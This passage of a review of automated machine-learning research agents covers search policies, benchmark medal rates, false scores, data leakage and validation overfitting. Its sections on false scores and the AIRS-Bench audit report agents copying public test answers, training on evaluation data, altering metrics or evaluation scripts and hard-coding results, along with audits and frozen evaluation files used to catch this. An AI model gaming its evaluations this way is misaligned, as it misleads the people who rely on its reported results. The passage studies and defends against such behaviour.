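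Zou and colleagues suggest that greedy search does well when many small changes improve the score and stalls when few do. When they sorted the tasks by how often changes helped, Autoresearch ranked first on the tasks with frequent improvements and sixth on the rest. They then built an agent that starts out greedy and branches out from its best programs once progress stops. It averaged 0.208, ahead of all the other agents. This only weakly supports the explanation, because they tested the new agent on the same 18 tasks that had suggested the idea.

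Monte Carlo search may have done poorly partly because of the 100-run budget. AIRA needed about 16 runs on average to beat the starting code, compared with 9 for Autoresearch, and it made a larger share of its gains in the second half than any other agent, so more runs might have helped it. Zou and colleagues also removed each agent's own code editor to make the comparison fair, which may have hurt some agents more than others.

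Variety alone did not seem to help. The number of distinct kinds of solution an agent tried had almost no correlation with its final result (0.01).

### Building on earlier programs or starting afresh

If elaborate policies barely beat a greedy one, the agent might not need to build on its earlier programs at all. It could instead use best-of-*N*, making *N* independent attempts and keeping the one with the highest validation score. AIDE's early results could not show how much the tree helped beyond simply making more attempts.

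Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran this comparison on MLE-bench-30 with AIRA₂. Both versions used eight GPUs and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In the version without evolution, each attempt began with no parent program and no memory of previous attempts.

| Time | Percentile rank with evolution | Percentile rank without evolution |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 59.9 | 54.7 |
| 24 hours | 71.8 | 64.0 |
| 72 hours | 76.0 | 65.2 |

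Between 24 and 72 hours, independent attempts gained 1.2 points and evolution gained 4.2. This would be expected if fresh attempts can reach only a limited score and further gains require building on earlier programs. Each figure has a standard error of about 3.5 points, which makes the gap at 24 hours look uncertain. But much of that error probably comes from differences in task difficulty, which affect both versions alike because they worked on the same 30 tasks.

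Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, this time with an equal number of attempts on each side. In each round, GPT-5 proposed 80 ideas for improving code that trains a small language model (124 million parameters), with 25 minutes per training run. After the first round, half of the new ideas were variants combining ideas that had beaten the starting code. For the other half, GPT-5 saw a sample of earlier ideas and had to propose something different. The share of variants grew in later rounds.

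The search and best-of-*N* started at about the same level. From the second round onwards the search was clearly ahead, and it stayed ahead when each had tried 240 ideas. This comparison covers one model on one task over three rounds, so it is weak evidence of how large the advantage would be elsewhere.

Reusing earlier results helps the search but can also narrow it too soon. Over about ten rounds, only Claude 4.5 Opus kept finding better solutions, while GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet levelled off early. On a second task, training a model to solve maths problems, Sonnet found a simpler training method soon after the start and spent every later round refining it. Sonnet reached its best accuracy, 69.4% compared with 48.0% for the starting code, just two rounds after the initial batch.

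### A case where the policy seemed to matter

MLEvolve (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the agent near the top of the February 2026 leaderboard, uses a more elaborate version of Monte Carlo search. Early in a run, it picks programs by UCT. As the run continues, it lowers the exploration constant and more often skips the tree walk, picking directly from the best programs found anywhere. Each one's chance of being picked is proportional to 1 divided by its rank, so with three such programs the best has a 55% chance, the second 27% and the third 18%.

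MLEvolve gives a new program a reward of −1 if it fails, 1 if it works, and 2 if it also beats the best score in its branch. UCT uses the average of these rewards instead of the average validation score, so a tiny improvement counts as much as a large one. When a branch stops improving, MLEvolve first shows the language model that branch's recent history, and later also the best programs from other branches. If the whole search stalls, the model combines several branches into a new one.

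On MLE-bench Lite, replacing MLEvolve's policy with ordinary Monte Carlo search cut the medal rate from 81.8% to 68.2%. The difference is only three tasks out of 22, so it isn't strong evidence for the policy. Removing MLEvolve's memory of past experiments also reduced the number of medals by three, and making it write each program in one go reduced it by two.

The ablation removed both the rule for choosing branches and the information about what happened elsewhere in the tree, which ordinary Monte Carlo search does not show the model. When Du, Yan and colleagues tested the parts separately, the review of a branch's own recent history mattered most. Picking from the best programs mainly improved solutions that were already competitive. The most important part is therefore closer to a better operator than to a better choice of branch, which agrees with Toledo and colleagues' findings.

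### Letting the model choose

All of these policies use only a program's score and its place in the tree. An engineer would use much more. The training log might show that a network was still improving when time ran out, or an error message might show that a whole approach depends on a package that isn't available. A validation score of 100% might indicate a bug. A language model can read all of this, so it could decide which program to return to.

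According to Du, Yan and colleagues, Gome, an agent from *Reasoning as Gradient* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026), uses the model's reasoning about past experiments to set the direction of the next change and keeps a memory of successful attempts. The analogy is with gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, which calculates which way to adjust each parameter instead of trying changes at random. The approach depends on the model's diagnosis being right, whereas a tree search can make up for some bad diagnoses by trying many branches.

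*ScienceFlow* (2026), from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, most directly tests a model's choices. Its agent saves the whole workspace, including trained networks and intermediate data, whenever it gets a result. Periodically, the language model decides whether to continue from the current workspace or restore an old one, and whether to pursue the same approach or a new one. In a competition to tell icebergs from ships in radar images, several neural networks failed to beat the best result so far. The model then restored an earlier workspace and trained decision trees on features a network had already extracted. Over the whole run, the validation loss fell from 0.110 to 0.060.

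The Huawei team rechecked seven such decisions from one run on a tabular task. From each saved state, they tried all four combinations of old or current workspace and same or new approach, three times each, for up to four hours. The model's original choice had the best average test result, or tied for it, at five of the seven points. Picking at random would achieve this at fewer than two points on average, ignoring ties. The worst mistake came near the end of the run, when the model carried on although restoring an earlier workspace would have done better.

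On MLE-bench Lite, removing this decision step lowered the medal rate from 80.3% to 66.7%, so the ability to go back seems valuable. The experiment does not show that the model chooses better than UCT would, because the version without the step had no selection policy in its place.

Another question is whether the model needs special software to keep track of the tree. In *MLExpert*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of harness, the software that connects a language model to its tools. Their own harness records each program as a node in a tree, and the model can list the nodes, return to one or mark its score as untrustworthy. The other was a general-purpose coding agent, either Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. They also trained a model for this kind of work, called MLExpert like the paper.

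| Language model | Medal rate, tree-recording harness | Medal rate, general-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77.3% | 72.7% (Codex) |
| GLM-5.3 | 72.7% | 77.3% (Claude Code) |
| Kimi K3 | 72.7% | 72.7% (Claude Code) |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.7% | 68.2% (Codex) |
| MLExpert | 72.7% | 69.7% (Claude Code) |
| MiniMax M3 | 68.2% | 54.5% (Codex) |
| Nex-N2.5-mini | 47.0% | 36.4% (Claude Code) |
| Ornith-1.5 | 39.4% | 47.0% (Claude Code) |
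| Qwen3.6-35B | 37.9% | 42.4% (Claude Code) |

GLM-5.3 did better in Claude Code than in the tree-recording harness, but only by one task out of 22 in a single run, and GPT-5.6 Sol did better in the tree-recording harness by the same margin. Averaged over the nine models, the tree-recording harness is ahead by about two points, or half a task. Du, Shi and colleagues took two of the general-purpose results from another paper, so the conditions may not match exactly.

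Neither harness uses an external search policy, yet a capable model with an ordinary coding agent can win medals on about three-quarters of the Lite tasks. AIDE with o1-preview managed 36% in 2024. A search policy written in code is evidently no longer necessary for good results on these tasks, but the table cannot show whether a fixed rule would beat the model's own choices.

### Medal rates in 2026

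Results on all 75 MLE-bench tasks have kept rising. The Huawei team reports a medal rate of 70.2% for ScienceFlow and gives the following figures for its strongest competitors. The last row repeats AIDE's result from the leaderboard.

| Agent | Language model | Low | Medium | High | All 75 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceFlow | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.3% | 74.6% | 44.4% | 70.2% |
| MLEvolve | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.3% | 64.0% | 46.7% | 65.3% |
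| Iris | Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.3% | 64.0% | 44.4% | 64.9% |
| Famou-Agent 2.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 80.3% | 64.0% | 42.2% | 64.4% |
| AIBuildAI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 61.4% | 46.7% | 63.1% |
| AIDE | o1-preview | 35.9% | 8.5% | 11.7% | 17.1% |

Four of the agents have the same medal rate on the low-complexity tasks, which make up MLE-bench Lite. Lite can therefore no longer separate the best agents, and it would show little of the benefit of a better policy. ScienceFlow's lead comes entirely from the medium-complexity tasks.

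ScienceFlow also had more time and hardware, with 24 hours and up to two GPUs per task, while MLEvolve had 12 hours and one GPU. The Huawei team estimates that ScienceFlow would have won medals on 63.6% of tasks with a single GPU, slightly below MLEvolve. Changing the language model made a similar difference. MLEvolve's medal rate was 61.3% with Gemini 3 Pro, four points lower than with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

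The ranking of agents on MLE-bench-30 depends on the measure. Hambardzumyan and colleagues list CobraAgent as winning medals in 78.9% of runs after 24 hours, against 72.2% for AIRA₂ with Gemini 3.1 Pro on eight GPUs. But AIRA₂ has the higher percentile rank (81.5 against 72.7) and won gold in 41.1% of runs, against CobraAgent's 16.7%.

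## How a training run becomes a score, and when the score is false

Every search policy, from AIDE's greedy rule to Monte Carlo tree search, relies on the scores recorded in the solution tree. In AIDE and many agents modelled on it, nobody checks those scores during the search.

### From finished code to a recorded number

In the invented cactus trace, program 5 added mirrored photographs and scored 97.9%. A number like this takes five steps to produce:

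1. The program divides the labelled photographs into a training part and a validation part.
2. It trains a network on the training part.
3. It predicts the answers for the validation part, compares them with the real ones and prints the accuracy.
4. A language model reads the printed output and picks out the score.
5. The agent's software stores the score in the tree, where the search policy uses it.

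For step 4, Toledo and colleagues used GPT-4o to record, in a fixed format, whether the run succeeded, a short summary and the validation score. According to Wang and colleagues, AIDE counts a program as working if it runs successfully and produces a value for the metric, even if that value is wrong.

Crashes and timeouts are the easiest failures to handle because they are visible. A timeout wastes more compute than a crash, since the program may have occupied a GPU for hours before the software stopped it, but neither puts a wrong score in the tree.

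Misread output can make a score false. A training log may contain the accuracy on the training photographs, the result for each of five folds and the final average. If the language model copies a training accuracy of 99.6% instead of a validation accuracy of 97.1%, the search ranks that program first. Hambardzumyan and colleagues report that brittle parsing often leads to missing or wrong scores.

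Ordinary code that extracts the score can also produce a false one. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a search for a prompt that would make a language model's grades match human grades. One revision replaced the grading rubric with a placeholder, and the model's output no longer contained the fields the parser needed. The parser silently filled in a grade of 3 everywhere. Human grades were closer to 3 than to the 4s and 5s that the original prompt produced, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The search promoted the broken prompt, and only a human audit caught the mistake.

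### Leaks

A program can also calculate its score correctly on data that no longer provides a fair test. Data leakage means that information from the evaluation data gets into training. Truong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LeakageDetector 2.0*, built a tool to detect three kinds:

- **Overlap:** the same examples appear in the training and evaluation data.
- **Preprocessing:** the program prepares its training data with information from the evaluation data, such as an average over both.
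- **Multi-test:** the engineer uses the same evaluation data again and again to choose between models.

Program 5 could easily have an overlap leak. If it mirrors the photographs before splitting them, with 80% for training, about 80% of the validation photographs will have their mirror image in the training part. The network can then do well by remembering photographs. *MLE-STAR* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a preprocessing leak, in which a program uses statistics from the test data to fill in missing values. Any tree search has multi-test leakage because all the programs compete on validation data, which makes the best score somewhat optimistic even when every program is correct.

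A leak can also give a model access to the tokens it is supposed to predict. In the search by Si and colleagues, the small language model learns to predict the next token of a text. The model processes a whole passage at once, so a mask in its attention mechanism (the part that combines information from different positions) hides later tokens from each position. Several times during early development, a proposed change to the attention mechanism let later tokens through. The model's predictions then look far better than they are, because its input includes the token it has to predict.

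*Build, Don't Play* (2026) reports a similar leak in a program for the card game Hearthstone Battlegrounds. The program tried out moves on copies of the current game, which seemed to raise its first-place rate by 23.6 percentage points. But each copy included the state of the random-number generator, so the trials revealed the cards and combat results that were coming in the real game. When each copy got fresh random numbers, the gain disappeared (−0.65 ± 1.14 points).

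### A perfect score from mismatched labels

Hambardzumyan and colleagues give a detailed example of a bug that produces a perfect score. In the LMSYS Chatbot Arena competition, entrants predict whether a person preferred the answer of chatbot A or chatbot B, or called it a tie. The measure is log loss, where lower is better:

$$L=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred in case *i*. A model that always gives each outcome a probability of one third scores log 3, or about 1.10. A model scores 0 only if it is certain and right every time.

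One agent's program reported a log loss of exactly 0.0. The error arose as follows:

1. The data had one column for each outcome, named `winner_model_a`, `winner_model_b` and `winner_tie`.
2. The program turned the three columns into a single label with a command that returns the column's name. A comment in the code wrongly said that it would return 0, 1 or 2.
3. The program then called the log-loss function from scikit-learn, a standard machine learning package, and listed the possible labels as 0, 1 and 2.
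4. None of the names matched these numbers. The function returned 0.0 instead of an error.

The function returns 0.0 whatever the model predicts. In a demonstration with three cases, Hambardzumyan and colleagues gave the true outcome a probability of 0.3 each time. The correct log loss is about 1.20, but the function returned 0.0.

### Why a false score does more harm in a tree

In a single attempt, this bug would spoil one result, and an engineer would probably be suspicious of a perfect score. A search is more vulnerable because it makes many attempts and favours the highest scores. If one program in 100 has the bug, a search that tries 100 independent programs has a 63% chance of including at least one program with the bug.

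The bug also spreads through the tree, because AIDE changes one thing at a time and revisions of a broken program will usually keep its validation code and report 0.0 as well. Suppose one revision corrects the labels and reports a correct log loss of 1.02. That score is much worse than 0.0, so the greedy rule returns to the broken parent. Log loss can't go below zero, so no correct program can overtake the broken one, and AIDE would submit a program with the bug at the end.

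Less greedy policies don't solve the problem. Suppose an evolutionary search has three valid programs with log losses of 0.98, 1.04 and 1.10. On the 0-to-1 scale that Toledo and colleagues use, these programs score 1, 0.5 and 0. If a broken program with a log loss of 0.0 is added, it scores 1 and the valid programs score 0.11, 0.05 and 0. The broken program then has an 86% chance of becoming the next parent, and the valid programs have almost equally low scores.

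The rank-based rule in AIRA₂ gives a single broken program less weight. But if two of its descendants inherit the bug and take the next two places in a population of ten, there is an 87% chance that the rule selects one of the three.

A false low score does less damage. The search may abandon a good program, but it doesn't build on the error.

### The AIRS-Bench audit

Some misleading scores come from shortcuts that a correct evaluation doesn't detect. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran AIRA₂ on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 tasks from recent machine learning research, each with a recorded best result. AIRA₂ beat the record on 11. They then audited the solution code by hand and found no integrity problem in 6 of the 11. The other five had these problems:

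| Problem | Tasks affected |
|---|---|
| Copied the test answers from a public source | Questions about financial reports |
| Trained on the benchmark's own evaluation data | Working out what a pronoun refers to |
| Used a pretrained model that had probably seen the benchmark | Code generation |
| Used a pretrained model already specialised in a nearly identical task | Two sentence-comparison tasks |

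These differ greatly in severity. On the financial task, one of the four runs looked up the answers and scored a perfect 1.0, against a record of 0.78. Choosing a specialised pretrained model is something many engineers would do. Hambardzumyan and colleagues point out that most of the performance then comes from the model's earlier training rather than from anything the agent devised, though they don't call the choice explicit leakage.

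All five tasks involve language or code, where test data is often public and many pretrained models are available. Five of the six clean results came from models trained from scratch, four on molecular properties and one on ride-share forecasting. The sixth was on Winogrande, a language task, which contradicts the paper's summary that every record-beating result on a language or code task raised a concern. The clean improvements ranged from 6% to 29% and came mostly from combining known techniques.

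AIRA₂ used the same configuration as on MLE-bench, where separate software scores each program against hidden answers. So the perfect score on the financial task was probably accurate, meaning the program's answers did match the hidden ones. But the score doesn't measure how well the program would answer new questions.

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, found such problems more often when they gave an agent scientific benchmarks in their original form. In a pilot with 12 tasks, the agent gamed the evaluation on five, in one or more of these ways:

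- It reported the score on a favourable part of the test set.
- It used test data to choose or tune its model.
- It changed the metric or the evaluation script.
- It wrote the final results directly into the code or copied old predictions.

Zhong and colleagues don't assume that the agent meant to cheat. The original code often didn't clearly define the metric or fix the data split, so the agent was free to choose one that made its score look better.

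### Moving the scoring out of the program

The most direct protection against the log-loss bug is to stop the program from scoring itself. In AIRA₂, a program outputs its predictions and separate software calculates the score. The program can't report its training accuracy or use its own version of the metric, and no language model has to find the score in a log. *ConflictGuide* (2026) applies the idea to AIDE by using a fixed executor that trains each program and computes its metrics. A language model still reviews failed runs but doesn't supply scores.

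Separate evaluation code can also have bugs, which affect every program it scores. The parser that filled in 3s was part of such code. Du and colleagues ran automatic checks on the scoring code when they converted old Kaggle competitions into 160 tasks, but human reviewers still had to remove six tasks with unresolved label or scoring problems.

AIRA₂ also hides the evaluation labels. Hambardzumyan and colleagues split the labelled data once, before the search. The agent trains on 80%, a hidden 10% is used to compute the scores that guide the search, and another hidden 10% is used to choose which program to submit. If program 5 mirrored its photographs before splitting them, its own estimate of its accuracy would be too high, but the official score would still come from photographs it had not trained on.

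Hiding the labels doesn't help if the answers are public, as they are on AIRS-Bench. Toledo and colleagues allow internet access only for software packages and pretrained models. This stops programs from downloading the answers, but they may still use a pretrained model that was trained on them. Programs also need the evaluation inputs to make predictions, so information from those inputs can still leak into training through preprocessing. And if the original data contains near-duplicates, a random split can put copies in both the training and evaluation sets, which raises every program's score.

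### Freezing the evaluation

Si and colleagues stopped the token leak by freezing the evaluation settings and having the network predict one token at a time. Later tokens are then absent from the input, so no change to the attention mechanism can reveal them. For their maths task, they put the validation code in a separate file that the automatic executor can't read or change.

*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar division in Karpathy's Autoresearch, between a frozen evaluation file and an editable training file. It notes that people who scaled up the loop saw over-optimisation of the validation metric as its main weakness. A metric can be the wrong one even when it is frozen. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026), reporting several metrics, explaining their purpose to the agent and having people check the results between runs all reduced the problem, though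 the agent itself never questioned the metric it had to optimise.

### Checking the code and the results

A language model can also look for errors before a program runs. MLE-STAR, by Nam and colleagues, extracts each program's data-preparation code, and a language model rewrites that code if it finds a leak. This could catch photographs mirrored before the split, but it would miss the log-loss bug, which is in the scoring code. A broader check can find more. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* reports that a code-fixing agent corrected 14 hidden bugs in its first pass, including one that would have run a job meant for eight GPUs on a single GPU for more than ten hours. But a reviewer who trusted the comment in the log-loss program would still think its labels were correct.

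Another way to find leaks is to make a task with a known maximum score. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) does this by flipping 20% or 30% of the labels in an artificial dataset. With 20% of the test labels flipped, a model that has learned the true rule will agree with only 80% of them, so a much higher score is evidence of a leak. This can test an agent's general habits, but a real Kaggle task has no known maximum.

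In Du and colleagues' harness, the model can mark a score as untrustworthy during the search. This can save the rest of the run if the model notices the problem and also deals with any descendants that inherited it. A leak that adds half a percentage point is harder to notice than an obvious sign like a log loss of exactly 0, because it looks like an ordinary improvement.

The last check is an audit of the finished work. After their pilot, Zhong and colleagues kept the test data away from the agent, had a second agent evaluate its submission and had a third look for misconduct. Auditors from three model families flagged every known case of cheating from the pilot and none of the later runs. They also agreed with one another when Zhong and colleagues had half of the later runs audited again. But the known cases were severe, so it is less clear how well the auditors would detect subtle ones.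 *DeltaML-Bench* (2026), whose agents also gamed their tasks, recommends human review for experiments with important consequences.

An audit at the end also can't recover wasted computing time. If the log-loss bug appeared in the second hour of a 24-hour run, the auditor could reject the final program, but the search would already have spent about 22 hours building on the faulty code.

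## Noisy scores and the gap between validation and test

A program with no bug or leak can still get a misleading score, because its validation set is only a sample. The error is often too small to matter to an engineer who trains one model, but a search that keeps the highest of hundreds of scores favours programs whose scores are too high by chance.

### A score as quality plus noise

If a program measures its score correctly, the earlier model of AIDE's scores loses its term for validation errors and becomes

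$$v=q+\varepsilon$$

Here *v* is the validation score, *q* is the program's true accuracy on new data, and ε is evaluation noise, which averages zero over many validation sets. For a model with true accuracy *q* and *n* validation examples, the noise has a standard error of

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}$$

If a model's true accuracy is 90%, the standard deviation (σ) of its score on 1,000 validation examples is about 0.95 percentage points. Roughly two-thirds of validation sets of this size would give a score within 0.95 points of 90%, and about one in twenty would be off by more than 1.9 points.

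Suppose a revision raises the true accuracy from 90% to 90.5%. If the old and new programs are each scored on their own random 1,000 examples, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 1.33 points. The real gain is much smaller than that, so the better program gets the higher score only about 65% of the time. A greedy search would reject about 35% of such improvements and accept about 35% of revisions that lower accuracy by the same amount.

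A shared validation set makes the comparison more reliable, because an unusually hard sample lowers both scores. The difference then depends only on the examples that one program gets right and the other gets wrong. If these make up a share *d* of all examples and the true gain is Δ, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sigma_{\text{diff}}=\sqrt{\frac{d-\Delta^2}{n}}$$

If the two programs differ in correctness on 4% of the examples, this is about 0.63 points, and the better program scores higher about 79% of the time. Larger validation sets make the better program more likely to score higher in both cases.

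| Validation examples | Correct ranking, separate splits | Correct ranking, one shared split |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 65% | 79% |
| 5,000 | 80% | 96% |
| 20,000 | 95% | over 99% |

AIDE's programs may each use a different split, so many of its comparisons may be of the less reliable kind.

### Chance in training

Training also adds noise. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) studied how often comparisons detect real improvements on five deep learning tasks. They found that the sample of data, the random starting parameters and the choice of training settings all markedly affected the results. Ideally, an engineer would repeat every comparison many times while varying all of these, but they say this takes too much computation to be practical.

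Suppose that retraining the same program with a new random seed shifts its true accuracy by about 0.3 points (an invented but plausible figure). When both programs are scored on the same 1,000 validation examples, the chance of ranking the 0.5-point gain correctly then falls from 79% to about 74%. Training each program three times and averaging the scores would raise it only to about 77%. Using 5,000 validation examples instead would raise it to about 84%. Unlimited validation data would raise it only to about 88%, because a larger validation set doesn't reduce the variation between training runs.

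A score gain from a lucky random seed can be partly real, though. In the set-up that Toledo and colleagues use, a program writes its test predictions in the same run that produces its validation score, so if lucky starting parameters led to a better model, the submission keeps that benefit. The lucky score still hurts the search, because later revisions have to beat it.

### The best of a hundred

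Suppose a search produces 100 programs, all with a true accuracy of 90%, and their errors on 1,000 validation examples are independent. The highest of 100 independent draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard errors above the mean. The top-scoring program therefore gets about 92.4% on validation, but its expected test score is still 90%.

| Equally good programs | Average excess in the best validation score |
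|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 points |
| 100 | 2.4 points |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points |

This selection bias comes from taking the maximum score, and it occurs even if no program has memorised the validation data. If the programs are equally good, the only harm is that the agent looks better than it is, but if they differ, the agent may also submit a program that scored well by luck and leave a better one in the tree.

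Errors made by programs in a real tree aren't independent, because most of the programs are revisions of one another and often get the same examples wrong. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania and colleagues (2019) found that models for the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet agree in their predictions far more than their accuracy alone would suggest. They also proved that such similarity reduces overfitting from reusing test data. In the example above, if any two of the 100 programs differ in correctness on only 4% of a shared validation set, the excess falls from 2.4 points to about 1.1. A more varied search is more likely to contain an excellent program, but luck can also inflate its best validation score more.

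### Shrinking a noisy score

Since the highest scores tend to include good luck, the best estimate of a program's quality is usually lower than its score. Suppose the true quality of the programs in a search follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance τ², and the noise follows one with variance σ². The expected quality of a program with score *v* is then

$$\mathbb{E}[q\mid v]=\mu+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(v-\mu)$$

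The fraction is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences in quality. If the programs' true accuracies average 89% with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the noise from using 1,000 validation examples has a standard deviation of 0.95 points, the fraction is about 0.53. A program that scores 92% then has an expected accuracy of about 90.6%. With 10,000 examples, the fraction would be 0.92 and the expected accuracy about 91.8%.

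When every score is equally noisy, shrinkage lowers the high scores without changing their order, so the agent submits the same program. Shrinkage can change the choice when some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose program A scores 91.8% on 1,000 examples and program B scores 91.5% on 5,000. AIDE would choose A, but the formula gives A an expected accuracy of 90.5% and B 91.1%.

A search would have to estimate μ and τ from its own scores. Because AIDE makes one change at a time, shrinking a revision's score toward its parent's estimated quality would probably work better than shrinking it toward the average of the whole tree. Shrinkage also assumes that errors follow a bell curve, so it gives little protection against a bug that produces a false perfect score.

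### Using the same validation data again and again

In the example with 100 equally good programs, someone could have written all of them before seeing any scores. In a tree search, however, the scores of earlier programs determine which programs come next, so information about the particular validation examples can build up in the code.

In an extreme example, 100 programs guess at random on 1,000 yes-or-no validation questions. The luckiest program will get about 54% right. If all 100 vote on each question, with the answers reversed for every program that scored below 50%, the combined program gets about 60% of the validation questions right, although it is still guessing on new questions. With 1,000 random programs, the vote reaches about 79%, while the luckiest single program reaches only about 55%.

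The vote uses only scores, so hiding the answers doesn't rule out this kind of overfitting, though it does make the scores the search's only source of information about the answers.

A real search overfitted almost this completely in *cua-speedrun* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate computers. A coding agent searched for the best way to choose 32 of 107 tasks and predict a new model's score on all 107 from its results on those 32. The agent had results from six models. Each method's validation score came from fitting it to five models and predicting the sixth, leaving out each model in turn.

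Over 34 candidate methods, the validation error on six models fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. The error on a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw, rose from 3.90 to 4.00. With so many ways to choose 32 tasks out of 107 and only six models to match, the agent could find a method that fitted those six without learning anything useful about the next one.

People can do the same thing by hand. During a competition, Kaggle shows a public leaderboard calculated on one part of the hidden test data and uses another part for a private leaderboard that determines the final ranking. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Higgs boson competition with close to 2,000 participants in which the team in first place on the public leaderboard finished eighth. The team said it had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. Its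 results showed a sharp peak on the public data that was missing from the private data.

### Limiting what the feedback reveals

One defence is to reveal less about the validation data with each answer. Dwork and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a reusable holdout, a set of held-out data that analysts can query many times. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, handles each query in this way:

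1. Calculate the result on the training data and on the holdout data.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, with some random noise added to the comparison, return the training result.
3. If they differ by more, return the holdout result with random noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

With a threshold of 2 points, if a program scores 97.0% on training data and 96.2% on the holdout, the analyst receives the answer 97.0% and learns only that the two scores are close. If the program scores 99.9% on training data and 95.0% on the holdout, the answer might be 95.2%, and the query uses up part of the budget.

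Thresholdout's budget limits how many overfitted ideas it can handle, and *The Generic Holdout* (2018) puts that limit at roughly the square of the number of holdout examples. A more practical problem is that many neural networks fit their training data almost perfectly, so training and holdout results would differ on nearly every query. Thresholdout would then use up its budget even on good programs.

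In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) designed a simpler method for competition leaderboards. It updates a team's score only when a submission beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and it rounds the new score. With a margin of 0.5 points, the reported scores in the invented cactus trace would be 95.0%, 97.0% and 98.0%. The programs that scored 98.2% and 98.3% wouldn't change the reported score, so the agent couldn't tell whether they were better.

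Blum and Hardt proved guarantees for the Ladder and found that it worked well on real submission files from a Kaggle competition. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) identified a weakness in the Ladder that can cause severe overfitting when the sample is small, which is also when a search most needs protection from overfitting.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, reduced the feedback still further and tested this on AI agents. For each new model, their agent received a single bit of information: whether the model had beaten the best so far. A rule like Autoresearch's needs only that bit to decide whether to keep or undo a revision. Standard Monte Carlo tree search needs the actual scores because it averages them.

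One-bit feedback makes it possible to calculate how wrong a validation score could be. The final model can depend on the validation data only through the sequence of answers, and there are only so many possible sequences. If the agent submits at most *T* models, the number of possible sequences up to the *j*-th improvement is at most

$$N_j=\binom{T-1}{j-1}$$

because the first model always counts as an improvement. With high probability, the validation score at that point is then within

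$$\varepsilon_j=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j/\delta_j)}{2n}}$$

of the true accuracy. Here δ<sub>j</sub> is the accepted risk that the bound fails at the *j*-th improvement. For 50 models, 5,000 validation examples and an overall risk of 5% spread over seven improvements, the bound is about 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. A sharper calculation for classification can roughly halve these figures. Even so, the guarantee is too loose to confirm a gain of half a point.

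### How much overfitting happens in practice

The vote among random guesses is a worst case, and ordinary machine learning overfits far less. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting, although entrants had repeatedly checked their work against the public leaderboard.

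This result allows for exceptions like the Higgs team. Chan and colleagues also saw submissions that had overfitted to the public leaderboard, so MLE-bench awards medals by comparing submissions with the private leaderboard.

The risk may still be greater for agents than human competitions suggest. According to Blum and Hardt, organisers often limit how frequently teams can submit and how precise the reported scores are. An agent that uses its own validation data has neither limit, and AIDE could try up to 500 programs per competition on MLE-bench.

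Bertran and colleagues provide more direct evidence from agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus, which they ran on eight datasets, including census records, photographs and text. Agents that received only one bit of feedback per model did at least as well as those that saw full scores. If the agents had been fitting their programs to quirks of the validation data, withholding detailed scores should have made that harder and lowered their validation results.

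In a second experiment, one agent searched with full validation scores, and another language model then summarised its winning strategy in a short prompt. A fresh agent received this prompt and the training data, but no validation data or earlier code. Prompts of 32 tokens were largely enough to reproduce the original performance. In one language-modelling case, 16 tokens were enough to match it, while 8 tokens left out important details such as the batch size, and performance fell sharply. A 16-token prompt can name an architecture and an optimiser, but it can hold little information about the quirks of thousands of validation examples.

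Bertran and colleagues also tried to make the agents overfit by giving them access to the validation data and telling them to maximise the validation result by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on separate held-out data. These gains disappeared when a fresh agent tried to reproduce them from a short prompt. So the agents could overfit severely, but they didn't when they had only scores and a neutral instruction to try a range of approaches. Each of the image and text datasets had at least 5,000 validation examples or several million tokens, so the result may not carry over to Kaggle tasks with only a few hundred validation examples.

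### What perfect selection would add

Toledo and colleagues measured how much agents lose on MLE-bench by relying on validation scores. They used an oracle, a version of the agent with access to the hidden test scores. In the first test, the oracle guided the entire search and chose the final program. The table shows how much this raised the medal rate on MLE-bench Lite, with DeepSeek R1 as the language model.

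| Agent | Gain from searching and selecting by test score |
|---|---|
| Monte Carlo search, new operators | 9.4 points |
| Evolutionary search, new operators | 12.4 points |
| Greedy search, new operators | 15 points |
| AIDE | 16.6 points |

In another test, the agents searched by validation score as usual and used the oracle only to pick the final program from the finished tree. This added 9 to 11.6 points, according to the results section (the introduction gives 9 to 13). It closed the whole gap to the full oracle for Monte Carlo and evolutionary search, and more than 60% of the gap for the greedy agents.

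The trees therefore often contained a medal-worthy program that the agent didn't submit. Choosing better could add more than the 5.7 points that Toledo and colleagues gained from new operators, and much more than the 1.5 points from Monte Carlo search.

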